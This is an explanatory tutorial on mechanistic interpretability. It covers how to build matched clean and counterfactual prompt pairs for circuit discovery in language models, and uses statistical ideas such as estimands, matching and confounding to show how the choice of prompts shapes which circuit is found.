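# Building Contrastive Prompt Datasets for Circuit Discovery with Matched Designs

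## What is a circuit, and what do contrasting prompts do in finding one?

In a language model, a circuit is a small part of the network that produces one particular behaviour, such as making a verb agree with its subject. The search for circuits, called circuit discovery, belongs to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain what neural networks do by the computations inside them. In most methods, a researcher runs the model on two prompts that differ in some chosen respect and looks for the places inside the model where the difference changes the output. A contrastive prompt dataset is a collection of such pairs, usually hundreds or thousands.

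### Transformers as graphs

Most language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a vector (a list of numbers) that also encodes the token's position. This vector is the starting value of the *residual stream*, a running total that the model keeps at every token position. The stream then passes through a series of layers. Each layer has several attention heads, which move information from earlier positions to later ones, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which works on each position separately. Heads and MLPs read from the stream and add their results to it. After the last layer, the model turns the total at the final position into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A higher logit means the model gives that token a higher probability of coming next.

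Because the stream is a sum, the input to any component is the sum of the outputs of the components before it. Researchers can therefore draw the model as a graph whose nodes are the heads and MLPs, with an edge from each node to every later node that takes its output as input. GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019 and circuit researchers still use heavily, has 12 layers of 12 heads and 32,491 edges. A circuit is a subgraph that connects the input to the logits and reproduces the behaviour largely by itself.

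*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) gives the best-known example, a circuit for indirect object identification (IOI) in GPT-2 small. The model reads "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". It can do this by finding the names, discarding the one that occurs twice, and outputting the other. The circuit has 26 attention heads and works roughly this way. Duplicate Token Heads detect that "John" has occurred before. S-Inhibition Heads (S for subject) pass that information to the end of the sentence, where it steers the Name Mover Heads away from "John", so that they copy "Mary" to the output.

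They measured success by the *logit difference*, the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the other name in the sentence. GPT-2 small averaged 3.56 across 100,000 prompts. A difference of that size makes the correct name about 35 times as probable as the other name.

Wang and colleagues generated their prompts from 15 sentence templates, filling in names, places and objects that are each one token long. The names follow the order ABBA or BABA, where B is the repeated name and the final A is the correct answer to the prompt. A third kind of prompt, ABC, serves as the counterfactual because it has three different names and therefore no right answer. Wang and colleagues made ABC prompts by replacing all three names with unrelated ones, but some later researchers use the same label for prompts that keep the first clause and replace only the second mention of the subject.

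| Prompt type | Example | Correct next word |
|---|---|---|
| ABBA | When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to | Mary |
| BABA | When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to | Mary |
| ABC, all names new | When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi gave a drink to | none |
| ABC, one name new | When Mary and John went to the store, Sally gave a drink to | none |

### Activation patching on one pair

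Activation patching is the basic experiment behind circuit discovery. In this example, the ABBA prompt in the table is the clean prompt and the "Sally" prompt is its counterfactual. A researcher tests one attention head as follows.

1. *Clean run.* Run the model on the clean prompt and record the logit difference between "Mary" and "John". Suppose it is 3.5.
2. *Counterfactual run.* Run the model on the counterfactual prompt and save the output of every component. No name repeats, so the model has little reason to prefer either "Mary" or "John", and the logit difference is close to zero.
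3. *Patched run.* Run the model on the clean prompt again, but overwrite the output of the chosen head with the output saved in step 2. All later components compute as usual from the altered stream.
4. *Comparison.* Record the logit difference once more. If it is now 2.5, the head's indirect effect on this pair is 1.0, out of a total difference of 3.5 between the two prompts.

Repeating steps 3 and 4 for every head and MLP shows which components carry the difference between the prompts to the output. Researchers can also patch a single edge, which changes only what one later component receives. Edge patching is more specific than patching a head, which alters the input of everything downstream.

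Replacing a head's output with its value from another prompt isolates what the head responds to more precisely than setting the output to zero. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates this with the prompt "The Colosseum is in". To complete it, a model must represent that the text is English, that the landmark is the Colosseum and that the sentence states a location. Zeroing a component disturbs the output if the component matters to any of these. Values from "The Louvre is in" change only the landmark, and values from an Italian translation change the language. This selectivity also means that patching misses components that respond identically to both prompts, however necessary they are. For example, the Louvre comparison would miss a component that registers "the answer is a place".

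An experiment by Wang and colleagues shows how much the interpretation of a patching result can depend on the partner prompt. They patched the outputs of the S-Inhibition Heads from several kinds of counterfactual prompt into clean IOI runs. The clean logit difference was 3.55. Values from prompts with different names in the same order lowered it to 2.45. Values from prompts that kept the names but swapped the first two, turning ABBA into BABA or the reverse, lowered it to −0.99. The model then favoured "John", although "Mary" is the right answer to both prompts in such a pair. Wang and colleagues inferred that these heads transmit mainly the position where the repeated name first appeared and, to a lesser degree, which name it is, two signals that neither counterfactual alone would have separated.

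The procedure above, called *noising*, puts counterfactual values into a clean run. *Denoising* puts clean values into a counterfactual run and looks for patches that restore the behaviour. Noising tests whether a component is necessary to maintain the behaviour, and denoising tests whether it is sufficient to restore it. The results can differ, as Heimersheim and Nanda explain with two toy circuits. In the first, component C gives the right output only if A and B both supply the right signal. Noising either A or B breaks the behaviour, so noising finds both. Denoising A alone has no effect, because B still carries its counterfactual value. In the second circuit, either signal is enough for C. Denoising then finds both components, but noising them one at a time finds neither, because the other still supplies the right signal. Real models contain arrangements of the second kind. When Wang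 and colleagues disabled all the Name Mover Heads at once, the logit difference dropped by only 5 per cent, because other heads took over the copying.

### From a dataset of pairs to a circuit

One pair says little about a task, so researchers repeat the measurement over a dataset. The usual pipeline scores every edge on every pair, averages the scores, keeps the edges with the highest averages and then checks whether those edges suffice. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, describe the averaging step in statistical terms: the mean score over the dataset is an estimate of an edge's expected effect over a wider population of prompt pairs. (They also found that the scores vary a great deal from pair to pair.)

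Exact patching is too slow for this at scale. It needs a separate run of the model for each edge and each pair, which for GPT-2 small and a thousand pairs comes to more than 32 million runs. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, introduced a shortcut, edge attribution patching (EAP), which estimates all the edge effects for a pair from two forward passes and one backward pass. In the notation of Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, the score of the edge from component $u$ to component $v$ is

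$$\text{EAP}(u \to v) = (z'_u - z_u)^\top \, \nabla_v L(s)$$

Here $s$ is the clean prompt, $z_u$ is the output of $u$ on the clean prompt, and $z'_u$ is its output on the counterfactual prompt. $L$ is a loss, such as the negative logit difference, and $\nabla_v L(s)$ is its gradient with respect to the input of $v$ on the clean prompt. The gradient is the rate at which the loss changes with the input of $v$, and the bracket is how far the patch would move that input. Their product approximates how much noising the edge would raise the loss, or equivalently lower the logit difference. Because the bracket is the difference between the source's outputs on the two prompts, an edge whose source gives the same output on both scores exactly zero.

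A straight-line estimate goes wrong where the loss curves. On a small model that completes Python documentation strings, Syed and colleagues found only a weak fit between EAP scores and exact patching effects ($R^2$ of 0.27). The worst case is a gradient that happens to be flat at the clean prompt: EAP then gives the edge a score near zero even if the full patch would change the output a good deal. Hanna and colleagues therefore averaged the gradient over several points between the two prompts, a technique called integrated gradients, and named the result EAP-IG:

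$$\text{EAP-IG}(u \to v) = (z'_u - z_u)^\top \, \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \nabla_v L\!\left(x' + \tfrac{k}{K}(x - x')\right)$$

Here $x$ and $x'$ are the sequences of token vectors for the clean and counterfactual prompts, and $K$ is the number of steps. At each step $k$, the model runs on a blend of the two prompts, which is mostly counterfactual at first and fully clean at $k = K$. Hanna and colleagues used five steps. The blend pairs tokens by position, so the two prompts must have the same number of tokens.

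Across six tasks on GPT-2 small, EAP-IG scores correlated above 0.8 with exact patching effects, and EAP scores correlated less on every task. However, EAP-IG was not consistently better at estimating the size of the effects. Its advantage was among the few dozen most important edges, which matter most to a small circuit.

The simplest way to select the circuit's edges is to keep the $n$ edges whose average scores are largest in absolute value. Using absolute values keeps edges that work strongly against the correct answer, which are also part of the mechanism. But because the scores are averaged first, an edge that helps on half the pairs and hurts on the other half can average out to zero and be left out of the circuit. Hanna and colleagues used a greedy search instead of simple ranking because it gave more faithful circuits, then removed any component missing either an incoming or an outgoing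 edge.

*Faithfulness* measures whether the selected edges are enough. The researcher runs the model on the clean prompts, lets the circuit's edges carry their normal values and feeds counterfactual values through all the others. Then

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{c - b'}{b - b'}$$

where $b$ is the full model's average logit difference (or other task metric) on the clean prompts, $b'$ is its average on the counterfactual prompts and $c$ is the average for the circuit. If $b$ is 3.5, $b'$ is 0 and $c$ is 2.8, faithfulness is 0.8. A score of 1 means that the circuit matches the full model, and 0 means that it does no better than the model on counterfactual prompts. Scores above 1 and below 0 also occur. Hanna and colleagues looked for circuits with 1 to 2 per cent of the model's edges and a faithfulness of at least 0.85.

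When the model responds almost identically to both prompts in a pair, the denominator $b - b'$ is tiny and the faithfulness ratio becomes very large. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) reports a related metric, the circuit's logit difference as a percentage of the full model's, which reached tens of thousands of per cent on single IOI prompts. Averaging those percentages gave much higher scores than dividing the circuit's average logit difference by the full model's average. The faithfulness calculation also uses the counterfactual prompts twice, in $b'$ and in the values patched into the excluded edges. A flaw in the pairs therefore affects both the search for a circuit and the test of it, so high faithfulness on the same pairs cannot rule out such a flaw.

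### Methods in current use

Until 2025, researchers mostly compared methods on tasks and metrics they chose themselves. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for mechanistic interpretability, provides a common set of tasks made up of IOI, arithmetic and two kinds of multiple-choice question. It fixes a counterfactual for every prompt because the counterfactual partly defines the task. For IOI, the counterfactual is the ABC version with one new name.

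The benchmark scores a method over many circuit sizes, from 0.1 per cent of the edges to all of them. One measure, the circuit performance ratio, is the area under the curve of faithfulness against size. The other, the circuit-model distance, is the area between that curve and the line at 1, so lower is better. On IOI with GPT-2 small, randomly chosen edges had a distance of 0.75 and EAP-IG had 0.03. Plain EAP also had 0.03 with counterfactual prompts, but 0.29 with average activations. Part of that gap arises because the benchmark also tests circuits with counterfactual values. EAP-IG did best on average across all tasks and models.

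These figures make small circuits look better than they are. Size runs from 0 to 1 on the horizontal axis, so circuits with 1 or 2 per cent of the edges contribute very little of the area. In earlier tests by Hanna and colleagues, which concentrated on small circuits, EAP-IG circuits for IOI levelled off at a faithfulness of about 0.6, while circuits from exact patching passed 0.8.

Newer methods mostly refine the same pipeline. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes an open competition on the benchmark, in which three teams entered eight circuit-finding methods. Gains came from averaging the scores of several methods and from discarding edges whose scores changed sign across resamples of the data. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) still treats EAP-IG as the state of the art and proposes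 a successor, CEAP. EAP-IG weights the gradient at each step equally, whereas CEAP weights it by how far the edge's activation moves in that step. Across fresh samples of prompts, CEAP's circuits overlapped with one another at least as much as EAP-IG's and were similarly faithful.

Nearly all of these methods need prompt pairs. Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) present a software library of 13 discovery methods in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, and 11 of the methods require a counterfactual for every clean prompt. They recommend EAP-IG as the default and write that constructing well-formed pairs is the practical bottleneck outside the standard tasks.

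### Matching in statistics

Statisticians have long worked on the similar problem of comparing two groups that differ in more than the property of interest. Suppose a study compares the lung function of smokers and non-smokers, and the smokers are older on average. The raw difference then mixes the effect of smoking with the effect of age. Age is a nuisance variable here, meaning that it affects the outcome but is not what the study is about. Matching deals with it by pairing each smoker with a non-smoker of the same age, and if possible of the same sex and occupation. Matching can only equalise variables the researchers have measured. In circuit discovery, the clean prompts and the counterfactual prompts form the two groups, and the target variable (in IOI, whether the subject's name occurs twice) takes the place of smoking. Length, template and word frequency are among the nuisance variables.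 Hanna and colleagues express much the same aim when they call their prompts minimal pairs. Circuit researchers have an advantage over epidemiologists because they can write the partner prompt themselves instead of having to find a suitable match among the people available. Even so, changing the second "John" to "Sally" removes the repetition but also replaces a common name with a rarer one, and a man's name with a woman's.

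## What quantity does a set of prompt pairs estimate?

The average score of an edge over a dataset estimates a quantity that depends on the prompts as well as the model. Statisticians call this quantity the estimand. *Choosing the Causal Estimand for Propensity Score Analysis of Observational Studies* (Greifer and Stuart, 2021) defines it as a causal effect with reference to a specific target population. In circuit discovery, the estimand depends on the value that replaces the edge's normal one, the direction of the patch, and the population of prompts over which the effect is averaged. Two studies of "the IOI circuit" that differ on any of these can report different circuits even if neither made a mistake.

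### The score of one edge

Activation patching borrows its central quantity from causal mediation analysis, which divides the effect of a cause into the parts that travel by different routes. Write $Y(x, m)$ for the model's logit difference when it runs on prompt $x$ while edge $e$ carries the value $m$, and $M_e(x)$ for the value the edge carries when the model runs on $x$ undisturbed. For a clean prompt $x$ and a counterfactual prompt $x'$, the score of the edge is

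$$S_e(x, x') = Y(x, M_e(x)) - Y(x, M_e(x'))$$

This is a *natural indirect effect*. It is indirect because the change of prompt reaches the output only through the edge, and natural because the replacement is a value that the edge really takes on some other prompt. (Méloux and colleagues subtract in the opposite order, which only flips the sign.) The score for a whole dataset estimates the expected value of this effect:

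$$\mu_e = \mathbb{E}_{(x,x') \sim \mathcal{D}}\,[\,S_e(x, x')\,]$$

$\mathcal{D}$ is the joint distribution of clean and counterfactual prompts, so it covers which clean prompts occur, which counterfactual prompts occur, and how the two are paired. Changing any of the three changes $\mu_e$, even if the model stays the same and there is no sampling error. Méloux and colleagues write that an edge's importance is "not a fixed property of the component".

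They tested this on GPT-2 small by making counterfactuals with random noise, which they added to the clean prompt's token vectors in amounts from 0.01 to 5. The set of important edges changed as the noise grew. In their view, small noise shows which components carry small deviations in the input, and large noise shows which carry large ones. In another experiment, on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct (a small chat model from Meta), they ran EAP-IG once with replacement values from the counterfactual prompt and once with average activations for each token position. For IOI, the two circuits had seven and six edges and shared only two. For subject-verb agreement, they had 25 and 22 edges and shared 21. The IOI circuits matched the full model poorly, giving a different answer on 69 and 82 per cent of prompts, so part of the difference between the two circuits may be chance variation.

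The direction of the patch also belongs to the estimand. The formula for $S_e$ describes noising. Denoising instead measures

$$P_e(x, x') = Y(x', M_e(x)) - Y(x', M_e(x'))$$

Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, treat noising and denoising as separate estimands and call them the natural and the pure indirect effect. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026) instead presents them as two estimators that arise from the natural indirect effect. The names are unreliable because Vaidyanathan and colleagues use "pure" for the quantity that Judea Pearl originally called "natural". A paper can avoid this confusion by printing its formula. $S_e$ and $P_e$ are equal when the edge adds the same amount to the output regardless of what the rest of the model does. Any difference between them measures an interaction between the edge and the other components.

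### What the pairs hold constant drops out

Miller and colleagues show how much the replacement value matters using a tiny transformer whose algorithm they knew in advance, because a compiler had written it into the weights. At each position, the model outputs the proportion of earlier characters that are the letter x. One edge runs from the input to the attention head in the second layer, and the head uses only the position of each token from that edge.

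Position 3 has the same encoding in every prompt, so replacing the edge's value with its value from another prompt changes nothing the head uses, and the edge scores zero on every possible pair. Replacing the value with zeros destroys the positional information, and the model fails. The edge is therefore in the circuit under zero ablation but not under resampling.

This had already led to a misleading comparison of methods. Conmy and colleagues, who introduced the ACDC discovery algorithm in 2023, had treated the edges needed under zero ablation as the correct circuit for this model. They then tested three algorithms that all use or approximate resampling, and none fully recovered that circuit. Miller and colleagues redefined the correct circuit as the edges needed under resampling and adapted two of the algorithms to work on edges. All three then recovered the circuit perfectly, both in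 this model and in a second compiled model.

Neither answer key is wrong. Miller and colleagues similarly argue that, for IOI, a researcher who wants the circuit to include the mechanism that decides a name should come next should use zero ablation, while one who takes that decision as given should use average activations from similar prompts. Similar reasoning applies to matched pairs. If the two prompts in every pair have the same length, a component that only tracks length scores zero, even if the behaviour depends on it. Matching on a nuisance variable therefore narrows the claim to how the model produces the behaviour given prompts of that kind.

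### Two orders of averaging

Faithfulness is an average too, and it has the same ambiguity. Let $m_i$ be the full model's logit difference on prompt $i$, $f_i$ the circuit's, and $R_i = f_i / m_i$ the fraction that the circuit recovers. As the previous section noted, averaging the individual $R_i$ gave the IOI circuit much higher scores than averaging $f$ and $m$ separately and then dividing. A short identity shows why:

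$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[f]}{\mathbb{E}[m]} = \mathbb{E}[R] + \frac{\operatorname{cov}(m, R)}{\mathbb{E}[m]}$$

The ratio of means is an average of the $R_i$ weighted by $m_i$, whereas the mean of ratios weights every prompt equally. For example, if the full model scores 4 and the circuit 3 on one prompt, and the full model scores 0.5 and the circuit 1 on another, the ratios are 0.75 and 2. Their mean is 1.375, but the ratio of means is 4/4.5, or 0.89. The covariance is negative here because the circuit outscores the full model on the prompt where the full model has little preference. The results of Miller and colleagues imply a negative covariance for the IOI circuit as well.

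The ratio of means measures how much of the model's total preference for the right name the circuit accounts for. The mean of ratios is supposed to describe the typical prompt, but does so poorly because a few prompts with a tiny $m_i$ can dominate it. Whichever average is used, the result also depends on the mix of prompts. Miller and colleagues found systematically higher faithfulness on BABA prompts than on ABBA prompts, so the same circuit would score higher on a dataset with more BABA prompts.

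### Which prompts the average covers

The effect of a treatment usually varies from person to person, so the average effect depends on which people are included. In the smoking example, where smokers are older on average, suppose that smoking does more damage to older lungs. The average damage to smokers is then greater than the average damage non-smokers would suffer if they took up smoking. The *average treatment effect on the treated* (ATT) is the average over people who had the exposure, here the smokers. The *average treatment effect on the controls* (ATC) is the average over those who did not, and the *average treatment effect* (ATE) is the average over everyone. *Matching Methods for Causal Inference* (Stuart, 2010) lists the ATT and the ATE as the most common estimands in non-experimental research.

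In circuit discovery the target variable is the treatment, so clean prompts are the treated group and counterfactual prompts are the controls. The average treatment effect on the treated (ATT) measures how much an edge matters on prompts with the lengths, templates and word frequencies of the clean set. The average treatment effect on the controls (ATC) measures the same for prompts that resemble the counterfactual set. These terms come from statistics and are not standard in circuit research.

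If a researcher makes every counterfactual by editing a clean prompt, and the edit changes only the target variable, the clean and counterfactual sets have the same mix of nuisance variables. The ATT, ATC and ATE are then equal, provided that noising and denoising give equal effects. The three quantities differ when the researcher collects the two sets separately, for example by taking sentences with and without some property from natural text and pairing them afterwards.

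Here is an invented case of that kind. A researcher has 100 clean prompts, 80 short and 20 long, and 100 contrast prompts, 30 short and 70 long. Within pairs of equal length, an edge has an effect of 0.8 on short prompts and 0.2 on long ones, in both patching directions. Li, Morgan and Zaslavsky (2014), in *Balancing Covariates via Propensity Score Weighting*, give a general formula that covers all the usual estimands. For a few distinct kinds of prompt it reads

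$$\tau_h = \frac{\sum_k n_k\, h_k\, \tau_k}{\sum_k n_k\, h_k}$$

where $n_k$ is the number of prompts of kind $k$ in both sets together, $\tau_k$ is the edge's effect on that kind, and $h_k$ is a weight that defines the population. The weights depend on the *propensity score* $e_k$, the probability that a prompt of kind $k$ is a clean one. For short prompts it is 80/110, or 0.73, and for long prompts 20/90, or 0.22.

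| Estimand | Weight $h$ | Share of short prompts in the population | Effect of the edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATT (like the clean set) | $e$ | 80% | 0.68 |
| ATC (like the contrast set) | $1-e$ | 30% | 0.38 |
| ATE (both sets together) | $1$ | 55% | 0.53 |
| Overlap-weighted | $e(1-e)$ | 58% | 0.55 |
| One-to-one matched | $\min(e, 1-e)$ | 60% | 0.56 |

The overlap-weighted effect gives the most weight to kinds of prompt that are common in both sets. *What is Overlap Weighting, How Has it Evolved* (2026) describes the equivalent group in medicine as the patients who are most comparable across treatments. One-to-one matching on length yields 30 short pairs and 20 long pairs, because there are only 30 short contrast prompts and 20 long clean prompts.

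With a cut-off of 0.5, the edge enters the circuit under four of these estimands but not under the ATC. Ranking the edges instead of using a cut-off does not remove the dependence on the estimand, because an edge with a constant effect of 0.5 would rank below this one under the ATT and above it under the ATC.

According to Tian, Yang and Ding (2026), in *Introducing the CP-plot for Causal Inference with Observational Studies*, the ATT exceeds the ATE by the covariance of the effect and the propensity score, divided by the overall share of treated units. In the example, the covariance is 0.075 and half of all prompts are clean, so the ATT (0.68) exceeds the ATE (0.53) by 0.15. The covariance is positive because the edge matters more on short prompts, which are also more likely to be clean. If the edge had the same effect at both lengths, the covariance would be zero and all five rows would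 agree. Tian and colleagues recommend plotting estimated effects against estimated propensity scores to see whether the choice of estimand matters, which a circuit researcher could do for each edge.

The sizes of the two sets also affect some estimands. Suppose the researcher collects 300 contrast prompts instead of 100, with 30 per cent of them still short. The ATT and ATC do not change. The ATE falls to 0.46, below the cut-off, because most prompts now come from the contrast set. The one-to-one matched effect rises to 0.68 because there are now enough contrast prompts to match every clean prompt on length. *Overlap, matching, or entropy weights* (2022) reports the same pattern in a simulation. With 17 per cent of units treated, the ATE was closer to the ATC, and the overlap and matching estimands were closer to the ATT. With 83 per cent treated, this was reversed.

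For most circuit studies the ATT seems the right default, since the usual question is how the model produces a behaviour on the prompts where it does so. However, Li and colleagues point out that in medical data the available sample often represents no natural population, so there is little reason to insist on an average over exactly that sample. The same is true of a set of fifteen IOI templates. Weighting to the overlap population gives the most precise estimate of any weighting in this family if outcomes are about equally variable in both groups. It suits two sets of found prompts that are only partly similar, as long as the researcher says which prompts dominate that population.

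The choice takes little computing time. Stuart explains that a study can estimate effects within subgroups and then combine them, weighting each subgroup by its number of treated units to get the ATT or by its total size to get the ATE. A researcher who stores edge scores separately for short and long prompts can compute every row of the table without patching again.

### Filters that change the population

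Circuit researchers rarely use all the prompts they generate. They filter them for sensible reasons, but each filter can change the population they are averaging over, and they may not report that change in their results.

A common filter keeps only prompts that the model answers correctly, on the grounds that there is no point looking for a mechanism where the behaviour is absent. Suppose the model in the example answers 90 per cent of short clean prompts correctly but only 40 per cent of long ones. The filter leaves 72 short prompts and 8 long ones, and the ATT rises from 0.68 to 0.74. For a stronger model that answers 90 per cent of both kinds correctly, the filter would preserve the original mix and the ATT would be 0.68. The two models would appear to differ in how much they use the edge, although its effect at each length is the same in both models.

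This filter also goes against Stuart's advice on matching, which is not to use outcomes when selecting the sample, because a researcher could then pick, even unintentionally, a sample that gives the desired result. Correctness depends on the logit difference, which is the outcome in a patching experiment. Even among short prompts, the filter will favour those on which the mechanism happens to work well. One can defend the filter as a definition of the population ("prompts on which this model succeeds"), but then the claim about the circuit must also be limited to those prompts.

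A second filter comes from the methods. EAP-IG, for example, needs pairs of equal token length. Common names like "Mary" are single tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary, but rarer names split into several pieces. Discarding pairs of unequal length removes many of the rarer names. Wang and colleagues avoided the problem by using only single-token names. Either way, the dataset gives little or no chance of finding any components the model may have for reassembling a name from its pieces.

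Matching also filters the data, and strict matching can exclude most units. Stuart cites a 1947 study that began with 671 treated and 523 control subjects and found only 23 pairs that agreed exactly on six categorical variables. A *caliper* is a milder rule that accepts a pair only if its members differ by less than some limit, such as two tokens of length. Units without an acceptable partner drop out, so the limit partly determines which population remains. Li (2011), in *Propensity Score Analysis with Matching Weights*, objects that after such matching it is unclear which subpopulations the study compares. Trimming has the same effect. Li and colleagues mention a dataset in which removing units with propensity scores below 0.1 or above 0.9 discarded 90 per cent of the sample.

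The one-to-one match in the example discarded 50 short clean prompts and 50 long contrast prompts. The remaining pairs are 60 per cent short, unlike either original set. Pairing the discarded prompts with each other would bring back all 100 clean prompts, but half the pairs would differ in length as well as in the target variable. Matching with replacement is better because it lets one contrast prompt serve several clean prompts. All 80 short clean prompts then get short partners, and the estimate returns to the ATT of 0.68. However, these 80 comparisons rely on only 30 short contrast prompts, so Stuart advises keeping track of how often each control is used.

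*Propensity-score matching analysis in COVID-19-related studies* (2024), a review of medical papers, recommends that every study state which effect it estimates, and notes that the effect in the remaining matched sample is a different estimand from the ATT and the ATE. For prompt datasets, the equivalent is a short table of the number of prompts of each length and template before and after every filter. Stuart adds that a rule for discarding units is easier to interpret if it refers to one or two named variables. Another researcher can rebuild a population described as "prompts under 20 tokens with single-token names", but not one described as "pairs that survived matching". Reweighting can correct for a filter that removed many of the long prompts, but not for one that removed all of them.

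### Redundant causes

Even with a well-chosen population, noising one edge at a time can give a score of zero to an edge that is sufficient by itself to produce the behaviour, as in the toy circuit where either of two signals was enough. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, compares this to two people who throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, when either rock alone would have broken it. More prompt pairs do not help, because zero is the true value of the estimand.

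Redundancy can also be partial. Mueller describes two neurons that feed a third whose response levels off. Suppose either neuron alone raises the output by 0.9 and both together raise it by 1.0. Noising one neuron lowers the output by only 0.1, while denoising one raises it by 0.9. The worked example relied on equal effects in both directions, but here they differ by a factor of nine. If a noising study of clean prompts disagrees with a denoising study of contrast prompts, the cause could be the difference in population, in patching direction, or both. Mueller endorses Heimersheim and Nanda's advice to patch in both directions.

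The choice of prompts can hide or expose redundancy between neurons. Mueller imagines one neuron that detects geographical terms and another that detects political terms, both of which help to predict the names of countries. On a narrow dataset where the two kinds of term always occur together, either neuron can make up for the loss of the other, so neither seems to matter. Prompts that contain only one kind of term would reveal each neuron's effect. Mueller therefore recommends varied datasets, but varied prompts are harder to match into pairs than prompts built from a uniform template.

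It is uncertain how often this happens. When Mueller wrote, nobody had demonstrated simultaneous redundancy of the two-rocks kind in a large language model. Components with similar roles often have additive effects, in which case single patches can detect each of them. Backup components were already well documented, such as the heads that stand in for the Name Mover Heads in IOI. Mueller expected single patches to find the primary component and miss the backup. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured the opposite in GPT-2 small. When patched alone, the backup Name Mover Heads had a noising effect of 0.74 and the primary ones only 0.14, because the backups made up for most of the loss when the primaries failed.

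They remedy this by changing the estimand. While patching a component, they hold some of the components downstream of it at their clean values so that these cannot compensate. The primary heads then scored 1.16 and the backups 0.60. Since a researcher seldom knows in advance which components to hold fixed, Vaidyanathan and colleagues average over many random choices, and they also patch sets of components together to capture joint effects. Across five tasks and three models, removing the circuits found this way damaged the task more than removing those from EAP-IG, and that damage exceeded the damage to other tasks by a wider margin. The benefit of holding downstream components fixed varied from model to model. The score is still an average over prompt pairs, so it depends on the choice of population, as the simpler scores do.

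## What counts as a confound when the researcher writes both prompts?

In medicine, the reasons patients receive a treatment often also affect their outcomes. If doctors give a stronger drug to sicker patients, the drug looks worse than it is. Researchers also observe only one outcome per patient, because nobody can both take the drug and not take it. Circuit research has neither problem, because the researcher decides which prompt the model receives and can run the same model on both prompts in a pair. Without random sampling, a repeat run gives the same logits, up to rounding error. Mueller describes neural networks as complete causal graphs that fully explain how any input becomes an output.

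If the logit difference is 3.5 on the prompt that mentions "John" twice and 0 on the prompt with "Sally", swapping one whole prompt for the other has an effect of exactly 3.5. No hidden cause can have distorted that figure or an edge's exact patching score on the pair. The analogy with observational studies becomes useful when the researcher attributes the 3.5, or the edge's share of it, to the repetition of a name, because the swap also changed other things.

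### One swap, several changes

A researcher can add or remove repetition only by editing the words of a prompt. Political scientists have the same difficulty when they test how people respond to texts. In *Causal Inference with Latent Treatments*, Fong and Grimmer call a property a *latent treatment* if an experimenter can manipulate it only by manipulating the text. They write a reader's response as $Y(Z, B)$, where $Z$ is the property of interest and $B$ is every other feature of the text that could affect the response. Assigning texts to readers at random makes the groups of readers comparable, but the texts can still differ in $B$. The difference in average response equals the effect of $Z$ if $B$ is independent of $Z$ or has no effect on the response.

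Fong and Grimmer invent an example in which negative campaign advertisements lower turnout by 8 percentage points on average. Only a quarter of the negative advertisements discuss policy, compared with two thirds of the others, and policy content itself affects turnout. Comparing the two groups of readers therefore gives a drop of 10.7 points, even though the advertisements were assigned at random. Fong and Grimmer call this *aliasing*, and 66 per cent of the 29 published survey experiments they reviewed were open to it.

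An analyst could correct the advertising figure by comparing advertisements with the same policy content, but a prompt dataset may not allow this kind of correction. If every counterfactual prompt has a rare name where the clean prompt has a common one, repetition and name frequency always change together. No adjustment can separate them, so the researcher has to write new pairs. It helps to draw the replacement name from the same list as the other names. The new name is then rarer in some pairs and more common in others, so effects that depend on the direction of the change tend to average out. But with three places for names, removing the repetition always raises the number of distinct names from two to three. These are two descriptions of the same change, so no pair of this form can separate them.

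The other condition, that $B$ has no effect, is harder to meet in circuit discovery than in a survey because it has to hold for every edge. Suppose a change in length raises the logit difference by 0.4 through one edge and lowers it by 0.4 through another. These effects cancel, so the logit difference stays the same, but both edges get nonzero scores. A researcher who checks only whether length affects the output would miss this.

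Changing one word in a prompt can change several properties at once. *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments* (Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey, 2018) examines surveys that describe a country as "a democracy" or "not a democracy" and ask whether people would support attacking it. It finds that the label also changes readers' beliefs about where the country is and about other traits that go with democracy in the real world, so the experiment reproduces much of the confounding found in observational data. Language models learn from text which properties go together, so we would expect a similar effect in them. Replacing "Colosseum" with "Louvre" changes the city, the country, the type of building and the century in which it was built.

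Dafoe and colleagues also tried to prevent these inferences. Asking readers to consider the scenario in the abstract did not work. Stating background details reduced inferences about those details and closely related ones, but not about others. Adding the same sentence of context to both prompts would probably remove only the differences that the sentence covers, though this is a guess about models based on evidence about people.

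The target variable may also be vague. *Compound treatments* can be carried out in many ways. *Compound treatments and transportability of causal inference* (2011) gives "prevention of obesity" as an example. VanderWeele and Hernan (2011), in *Causal inference under multiple versions of treatment*, discuss surgery performed by several surgeons with different success rates. The average effect of surgery is still well defined, but it depends on which surgeons operate on which patients. "Removing the repetition" is a compound treatment because an ABC prompt can do it with either one new name or three.

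VanderWeele and Hernan distinguish treatments that are assigned before their details are settled from treatments that are defined by details already settled. A patient is assigned to surgery and then to a surgeon, whereas someone exercises for 40 minutes and so falls into the group "at least 30 minutes". Prompts are like exercise because the text comes first and determines whether the label "contains a repeated name" applies. Comparing the two labels therefore means comparing typical texts from each group, including everything else those texts have in common. Epidemiologists often do not know the details that led to such a label, but a circuit researcher has the complete text. As Fong and Grimmer say of texts in general, "Every possible confounder is contained within the text", so a researcher who thinks of one can measure it.

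### Subtraction and interaction

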